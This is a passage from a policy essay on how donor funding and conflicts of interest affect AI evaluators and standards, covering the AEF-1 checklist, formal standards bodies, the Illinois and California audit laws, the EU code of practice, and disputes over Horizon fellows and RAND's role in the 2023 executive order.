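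The letter cites METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. All three helped write it, so their adoption doesn't show that anyone else supports it. The list of signatories is more impressive because it includes Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in facial recognition, and Rob Reich, the critic of big philanthropy, neither of whom depends on the donors Bak-Coleman worries about. But they were endorsing the letter, which mentions AEF-1 only as one example of suitable terms.

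### Bak-Coleman's loopholes

People involved in the project replied to Bak-Coleman's first article on the forum by pointing to AEF-1. After reading it, Bak-Coleman published a second article on 3 December 2026 about an imaginary evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. The father who invested in the company also funds the evaluator through his charity. While Andy is assessing his old company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

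The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also contains the general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which Andy would plainly be violating. The disagreement is over whether a general duty is enough when evaluators apply it to themselves.

The checklist's wording on employment supports Bak-Coleman. The question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left such a company last month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR had announced in its November 2025 progress report that he came from OpenAI, so it was not hiding this, but a reader of the risk report's checklist would not have learned it.

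The checklist has no question about job offers either. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment of the company, and METR correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. The public still found out through general disclosure, since Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. A stricter rule would have kept the evaluator off the assessment.

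The AEF-1 authors almost certainly knew about stricter rules. A month after AEF-1 appeared, a paper by Brundage and colleagues recommended cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Its co-authors include Stosz and at least three other AEF-1 authors, though they may not endorse every recommendation. They may also have thought the field was still too small to staff its assessments under such a rule, which would be a reason to leave out a ban but not a question.

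Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 would let a developer's competitor control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman concedes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The wording of section 2.2 does allow a competitor to control the evaluator, but the rules later adopted by SecureBio and in the open letter would largely prevent it.

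Friendships are harder to write rules about than financial interests. AEF-1's recusal rule covers direct equity held by evaluators and their immediate family, but leaves out friends and former colleagues. METR discloses that its staff have friends at AI companies, but it does so under its own policy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating assessors, which would at least stop the same people from spending years alongside the same developer.

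Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot address assessors' fear of losing future access, but rewriting the standard would not help much. The fear comes from the developer's power to choose its assessors, and AEF-1 binds only assessors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also notes that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an earlier critique on the forum LessWrong, called evaluators the developers' subordinates. The AI Evaluator Forum seems to accept the point, since it asks in its letter for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after unflattering findings.

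The last gap, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, matters most for funder influence. Section 2.2 restricts the developer's control but does not mention a donor's. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* has a similar gap. It treats philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, and a provider's computing credits as resources that it only partly controls. That makes sense for grants already received, but not for next year's grant. An evaluator could disclose a donor's shares under the general duty in section 2.4 if it knew about them and thought them relevant, but with pooled funds it often would not know. AEF-1 could instead require evaluators to ask any donor that supplies, say, a tenth or more of their income to declare its holdings in AI companies, and to publish the donor's answer or refusal.

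Evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, so better questions would help only if they answered honestly. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would set rules of conduct for evaluators and periodically review whether they were fit for the work.

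### How formal standards bodies work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Companies and nonprofits can send experts through these bodies to argue over the wording, but the national bodies vote. The committee first seeks consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and which does not require unanimity. A draft then passes the main ballot if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. National bodies commonly invite public comments on the draft, and the committee must address the comments these bodies submit.

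A formal standard typically takes about three years. METR's proposal reached the Seoul summit eight months after publication. In Europe, two standards organisations known together as CEN-CENELEC set up an AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to deliver standards supporting the EU's AI law by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed that key drafts that pass the public enquiry can skip the final vote, which is one of the safeguards that distinguish a formal standard from a quick one.

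Formally open committees also favour organisations that can afford to take part. Some national bodies charge for membership, and following one standard can take a large part of an expert's working time for years. A big developer can easily cover that expense, but a nonprofit with ten staff may have to drop another project. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify came from companies or consultancies. The EU pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part in European standardisation, but they have no vote.

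SaferAI takes part in formal work on AI risk management standards, which fits Campos's complaint that responsible scaling policies had ignored that tradition. Donations to such a nonprofit fund one participant among many. Its experts have to persuade people from companies and other countries, who have ample opportunity to object, before their wording enters the standard. METR, by contrast, could publish its proposal without anyone else's agreement, although it still needed developers to like it.

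The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 on a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members", so the companies have the final say. Governments have drafted guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, offers advice to outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

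Even members of the network may have little say. Kenya is a member, and its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint test of AI agents. But Singapore and Britain led the test, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

In one respect, the formal process makes influence harder to trace. AEF-1 and RAND's report list their authors, so a critic can look up who employs them and who funds the employer. A published ISO standard lists no individual authors, and the working drafts are not public. If a sentence from SaferAI was still in the standard after three years of objections, an outsider might recognise it by comparing the texts, but could not tell who had supported it or what the committee had rejected.

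## How laws and official agreements take up outside standards

Neither an ISO standard nor a METR review has legal force until a government gives it some. A government can ask companies to say how they use a standard, or go further and make the standard binding on everyone. Who paid for an outsider's work matters more as the work gains legal weight.

### A pledge with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page text. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external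 auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee receive all the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so developers will be writing their own rules.

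The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and "will aim" to have had the board committee review their compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the hiring commitment by signing a contract on 31 December. Four weeks is also little time to find an auditor, which favours organisations that a developer already works with.

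Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Anthropic, for example, could presumably choose METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, or Accenture, which Anthropic pays.

The article discloses that Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The gap is real, but some of the proposed remedies would be good for Schellman's business. Minimum qualifications and accreditation suit an already accredited firm much better than a young nonprofit. Desai also thinks readers should be wary of an assessor that helped design the controls it is reviewing. This is awkward for METR in particular, because it helps developers write their safety policies.

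### A duty to explain

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces a later California law.

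This duty requires a developer to describe its approach, but not to adopt any particular standard. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it uses a few ISO standards and finds the rest unsuitable, which would at least give outsiders a statement to criticise.

The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" gives nonprofits limited room to influence which standards apply. METR's document on what developers' safety policies have in common is an obvious source to cite as evidence of a consensus. AEF-1, which assessors wrote for one another, is harder to describe as an industry consensus. The phrase also allows companies to settle the consensus among themselves.

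New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks. The law firm Akerman noted in 2026 that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill had support from both parties, passing the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

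The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under the law.

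The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act. Under that section, a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models before or when it releases them, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Most of the detail the auditor checks therefore comes from the developer's own framework. If one company promises to test whether each new model helps with pathogens and skips the test once, the auditor must report a deviation. A second company that promises to test once a year and does so passes, even though it tests less often than the first.

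The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. But the act does not require the auditor to decide whether the models are safe. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic went further than an Illinois audit has to, because they assessed whether the company's conclusions about risk were right.

The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of them. The developer chooses its auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. An auditor who writes a harsh report will still receive the agreed fee, but the developer may not hire it again the following year.

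Kalkar and colleagues summarise the independence rule as requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. The act's wording is narrower. It bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", but it doesn't define a financial interest. Owning shares surely counts. A fee for the audit can't count, because the act allows it. The rule is unclear about many other financial ties, as applying it to some existing assessors shows.

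| Assessor | Financial tie | Likely result in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in it in 2025 | Anthropic could not retain it while holding the stake, but OpenAI could |
| Epoch AI | Owns AI and semiconductor stocks | No developer whose shares it owns could retain it |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays it and helped it set up an evaluation practice | Eligible if it only receives fees, doubtful if Anthropic shares in the profits |
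| METR | Uses developers' models for free | Probably eligible, since free use gives it no stake in the company |
| Redwood Research | Depends on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have held Anthropic shares | Probably eligible, since the shares are not Redwood's |

The last row matters most for funder influence because its wording doesn't cover shares held by a donor, who is neither the developer nor the auditor. An auditor could receive its entire budget from a large Anthropic shareholder and still audit Anthropic. A court might read the wording more broadly if the donor controlled the auditor, but an ordinary grant doesn't amount to control.

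A donor-funded nonprofit would therefore probably qualify. The act doesn't require an auditor to be a company or charge a fee, so METR could do the work for free. Its size isn't an obvious obstacle either. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people, or 27.5 person-weeks. Six audits of that size would take 165 person-weeks, or roughly three and a half people working for a year, though checking every duty in section 10 might well take longer.

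The Illinois act's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" is a less obvious obstacle. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" for the rules of their own professional body, which require independence in appearance as well as in fact. If the act refers to those rules, an auditor that has close friends at the developer, or that helped write the framework it is checking, could violate them. If it refers to the practices of careful AI assessors, AEF-1 could qualify. The act doesn't specify which meaning applies, and the answer could determine whether accounting firms or nonprofits get most of the work.

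The disclosure rules are stronger than the ban on financial interests. Each report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. On any sensible reading, that would include an evaluator's job talks with the developer, such as those one METR evaluator had in 2026. The developer publishes the report within 30 days and may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It could not remove a conflict just because it was embarrassing. But the rule covers only the conflicts of "personnel", not those of the organisation's donors.

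An auditor also gets a legal right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The state has a weaker right. Officials who ask for the report receive a redacted version, so they will depend a good deal on the auditor's judgement, which they cannot fully check.

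A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.006 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. For the larger company, bad publicity would probably be a greater threat than the penalty.

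### States that choose the assessors

In Illinois the developer picks the assessor, while California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state decide which assessors are qualified. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that a government has licensed or designated. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, so it demands less of them than the Illinois act does, but it gives the designated assessors an official status that the Illinois act does not.

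Nonprofits can apply, since the law lists them among the possible AI auditors. The law's independence criteria are broader than those in Illinois. The agency must consider whether an applicant ensures that "financial relationships" do not affect its judgement, a phrase that could easily include donors. It must also consider whether the applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which might be a problem for METR while six of its staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic. An IVO may charge the assessed company reasonable market rates.

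Once designated, an IVO must report each year on changes to its "sources of funding" that bear on its conflicts of interest or independence. Illinois and AEF-1 have no comparable provision on funding. However, the IVO initially decides which changes are relevant, so an assessor that thinks its largest donor's shareholdings are irrelevant might leave them out in good faith.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given private assessors far more power. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a summary of one in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models against their own requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

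The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. This is normal in California, where lawmakers often carry bills sponsored by outside groups, and the legislature didn't accept everything in the proposal. But Fathom also published some of the evidence of public demand. Kalkar and colleagues cite its finding that 67 percent of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs. Few people had heard of IVOs before a pollster described them, so the wording of the description probably affected their answers a great deal.

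California also passed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a trial in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer for assessment. Because the state chooses the standards, a donor-funded IVO there would have less room to impose its own view of which risks matter.

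The California and Illinois laws could end up working together. Illinois requires an audit but doesn't identify competent auditors. California will designate such auditors under a law that doesn't require audits. A developer that needed to show the Illinois attorney general that its auditor was competent could choose one that California had designated. California's criteria would then influence audits in Illinois, even though the Illinois legislature never voted on them.

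### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would have the government choose assessors and make their use mandatory. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills, which gives their status as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who chooses or approves assessors | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | The developer | Yearly audit from 2028 |
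| California SB 813 | Enacted | Government Operations Agency | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | None |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Nobody, since it only orders a study of IVOs | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly CAISI | Audits twice a year |
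| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Assessment twice a year |

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would be valuable to a nonprofit such as METR, which had $5.4 million in net assets at the end of 2024 and could have lost much of it to a single lawsuit from a developer. But it would also protect careless IVOs, so people harmed by a bad assessment would have little recourse.

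AI developers, like donor-funded groups, offer lawmakers ready-made text. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in early June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

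None of this looked close to passing on 30 September, when Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. If Congress does act, a developer could satisfy the Illinois act by following the federal law, provided the state has designated it as having audit and reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to its own. The state can even designate a federal guidance document on the same basis. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify, because it has no binding requirements to compare.

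### Presumption of conformity in Europe

European law gives private standards more weight than any of these American laws do. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems and general-purpose models that follow a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. A European standards organisation writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

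The standard is voluntary in principle. A developer may prove compliance in some other way, but it must persuade regulators that its method is good enough, while a competitor that followed the standard is presumed to comply. Most companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard. Those who win arguments in JTC 21, the European committee in which SaferAI and many companies take part, therefore affect what most developers do.

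Standards take years to write, so the AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Developers who neither sign the code nor follow a standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

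Donor-funded work had a visible part in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed to lead the drafting included Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. The third draft, from March 2025, named RAND's SL3 as the minimum level of security. The final text instead requires developers to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

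This is about as close as a donor-funded organisation's standard has come to having legal effect under its own name. The final wording keeps much of the substance, since SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Companies, governments and campaigners also commented on the drafts, so the code is not RAND's or any donor's work. But RAND's classification was available when the drafters needed one, partly because someone had funded research on the subject before any regulator asked for it.

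### When a private standard becomes law

The strongest route is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation names a private standard and makes it binding. In 2008, for example, the US Congress required toymakers to follow the toy standard of ASTM International, a private standards organisation. It did so by providing that the standard "shall be considered to be consumer product safety standards" issued by the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

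Congress also provided for updates. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the commission objects within the first 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. Ordinarily, a federal agency that incorporates a standard in a regulation adopts one particular edition and has to act again to adopt a later one.

Two general rules push federal agencies towards private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use "technical standards that are developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless this would be illegal or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines such a body as one that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process, offers an appeals process and decides by consensus.

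These conditions exclude most of the documents that donor-funded assessors have produced. METR published its responsible scaling proposal without consulting a balanced committee, RAND's security levels were published in a research report, and AEF-1 came from a small group of assessors. The circular still lets an agency use such documents where they serve its purpose better, but they don't get the official preference. To get it, the assessors would have to take their ideas through a body such as ASTM, or through ISO's American member, where developers and everyone else could object.

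The preference therefore makes it harder for a single donor to buy a standard, but it offers less protection against developers' influence. In a field that changes every few months, an agency can also decide in good faith that waiting three years for a consensus is impractical.

American AI laws have so far tended to name the government's own documents. In Texas, for instance, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal agency that houses CAISI) or another recognised framework. Donor-funded researchers can comment on such documents, but a federal agency has the final say.

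### How much power can a private body have?

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private organisations. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, which grew out of these cases, a private body may advise, propose and calculate, but a public official must have the authority to decide.

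The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from phone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit, whose board consists largely of people from interested groups, estimates how much the programme needs. The challengers said the nonprofit was in effect setting a tax. The court rejected this argument by six votes to three, because the nonprofit works under the FCC's rules and the FCC makes the final decision.

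Most of the AI laws fall well within this rule. An Illinois auditor only reports, and the attorney general decides whether to go to court. The federal bills would be safest from a constitutional challenge if an IVO's finding led to a decision by the Department of Commerce. A developer would have a much stronger case if an IVO's refusal to approve a model automatically blocked its release. State constitutions can set stricter limits. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight the boll weevil.

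However, the doctrine does little to protect against funder influence. It requires only that an official have the authority to reject a private body's work, even if the official lacks the knowledge or time to do so. Under the FCC's rules, the proposed charge counts as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. An agency that lacked AI experts and signed whatever an assessor drafted would face little risk of losing in court. Theories of ideological capture describe this weakness.

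Courts have also considered whether citizens may read privately written rules for free. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal materials online, and an Irish group asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required disclosure. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that had become law without infringing copyright, since its use was non-commercial.

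The European ruling should help critics of AI standards, who could compare a harmonised text with a nonprofit's earlier proposals, although the drafting stays private. Standards organisations earn part of their income by selling their documents, while AEF-1 and RAND's report are free to read because donors and other funders have already paid for them. If the rulings make standards harder to sell, a government in a hurry may find free, grant-funded ones more attractive.

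### In law and in practice

Governments rely on donor-funded bodies much less in law than in practice. The Illinois act, SB 813 and the EU's AI Act define what an assessor must be able to do, or which process a standard must go through, without naming METR, RAND's security levels or AEF-1. They give foundation grantees no privileged position, and donor-funded bodies have to compete with accounting firms, consultancies and committees full of companies.

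The laws have adopted a structure from outside standards. Under the Illinois act, a framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its review of those mitigations before deployment, and its use of third parties. Four of the five components in METR's 2023 proposal are recognisable in these requirements. The act doesn't require the fifth, a readiness to pause, but a developer that has promised in its framework to pause can face a penalty in Illinois for breaking the promise. The act also makes outside scrutiny compulsory, whereas the Seoul commitments had reduced it to an option.

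Legislators may have taken this structure from developers' existing policies rather than from METR, and developers had their own reasons to accept a law built on documents they already published. Subject to that doubt, the adoption of this structure is probably the largest legal effect of any donor-funded work in the field. The structure also limits which risks the audits cover. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. This definition excludes biased hiring software. Kalkar and colleagues object that such laws put an agenda defined by developers ahead of more common harms. Their organisations evaluate AI in everyday use and would gain from a wider remit, but their description of the laws is accurate.

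In practice, governments depend on these bodies for advice and findings. The European AI Office, for example, pays METR for advice on loss of control, though no statute required it to choose METR. Such choices are reasonable when few people have the expertise, but they lack the safeguards that come with legal routes, such as balanced committees and published criteria. Sometimes outsiders cannot see what a government has relied on. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, and three months later a coalition was still asking the White House to release it, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework's tests came from CAISI, the developers or a foundation's grantees.

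California will soon turn such advice into official criteria. When the agency writes its rules for IVOs, it must consider existing standards, including those published by AI auditors, so AEF-1 is eligible for consideration. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts". Many of these safety experts work for organisations that depend on the same few donors. SB 813 requires designated IVOs to report changes in their funding, but it does not require this of the working group members who will help set the criteria for IVOs.

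## Disputed cases of funder influence on AI policy

Donor-funded experts were working inside the American government well before California planned its working groups. Reporters and politicians have accused the donors of using these experts to steer AI policy. The best-known disputes date from 2023 and 2024 and concern paid fellows in Congress, an executive order, some research grants and a California bill. In each case, one can ask what access the funded people had, whether the policy matches what they proposed, who else wanted it, and what happened to it.

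### The Horizon fellows

Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical experts for policy jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

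Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, each of the three had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro overstates the case in calling this influence covert, because Open Philanthropy listed the first fellows and their hosts on its website, including the one in Heinrich's office.

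There is much less evidence that the fellows changed any policy. The critics Bordelon quoted feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from the harms AI was already causing. The AI researcher Deborah Raji charged instead that Open Philanthropy wanted licences for AI developers because only a few rich companies in its network could cope with them. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes Raji and an Open Philanthropy spokesman, who denied that the organisation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and Raji's charge would be much stronger if someone found a licensing clause that a fellow had drafted.

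In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot says that fellows and host offices choose each other and together decide what the fellow works on. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme because Zwetsloot had no legal entity of his own, but he says he ran it independently. He also says Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. One fellow checked AI tools for fairness and another helped run a free COVID test programme, which suggests that the donor was not dictating an agenda about human extinction.

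Horizon's rule resembles the assessors' rules on editorial control and has the same limit. A donor who simply wants more people in government to understand advanced AI can achieve that by paying for the fellows, without dictating anything. The effect also outlasts the grant, since every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

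The closest thing to a match between a fellow's presence and a bill is the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked, for its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. But people worried about China's military also want these limits, and Banks had already written letters about the chipmaker Nvidia with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The article counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentions some who have published essays against the apocalyptic view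 of AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still calls the arrangement a conflict of interest because, he says, the AI industry is placing staff where they might write its rules. That description isn't quite accurate, since Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but its main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the 1970 law to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the center. The center had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers thus covered his salary while he helped design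 limits on chip exports, whereas Horizon's donors pay its fellows. Buchanan says he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so his ties to the center don't show that anyone told him what to think.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny went on to run RAND, whose part in President Biden's executive order on AI is easier to examine because one can compare the order with earlier testimony by Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND who had previously worked on technology policy in the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations six weeks before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023.

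How much of the executive order RAND wrote is disputed. Politico reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Another reply, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), was that RAND exists to do research and share it. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week.

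RAND's leaders could reach the White House without a donor's help. Matheny's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) lists his earlier posts on the National Security Council and in the intelligence agencies, so officials were dealing with former colleagues. Open Philanthropy's gifts may have affected how much work on AI RAND's leaders could do, rather than their access to officials.

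In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but the texts do not support this claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Report computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; plan rules making cloud providers report foreigners who train certain large models |
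| Require security against theft for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the same threshold report their security measures |
| Independent assessment, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Developers report the results of safety tests |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing similar in the provisions on testing and reporting |
| Identify the customers of gene-synthesis companies | Create a screening framework that covers customers; researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from companies that follow it |
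| Screen longer synthetic sequences for pathogens | The same framework covers dangerous sequences |

The order addressed the subjects of at least five recommendations but usually required less than they proposed. It came closest on gene synthesis, though it put the duty on federally funded buyers instead of the companies. Alstott wanted assessors to be able to block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can block a rocket launch after a review. Section 4.2 of the order required developers to send the government information but not to get its approval (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold for clusters was also looser. The leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so the order's figure corresponds to about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's number.

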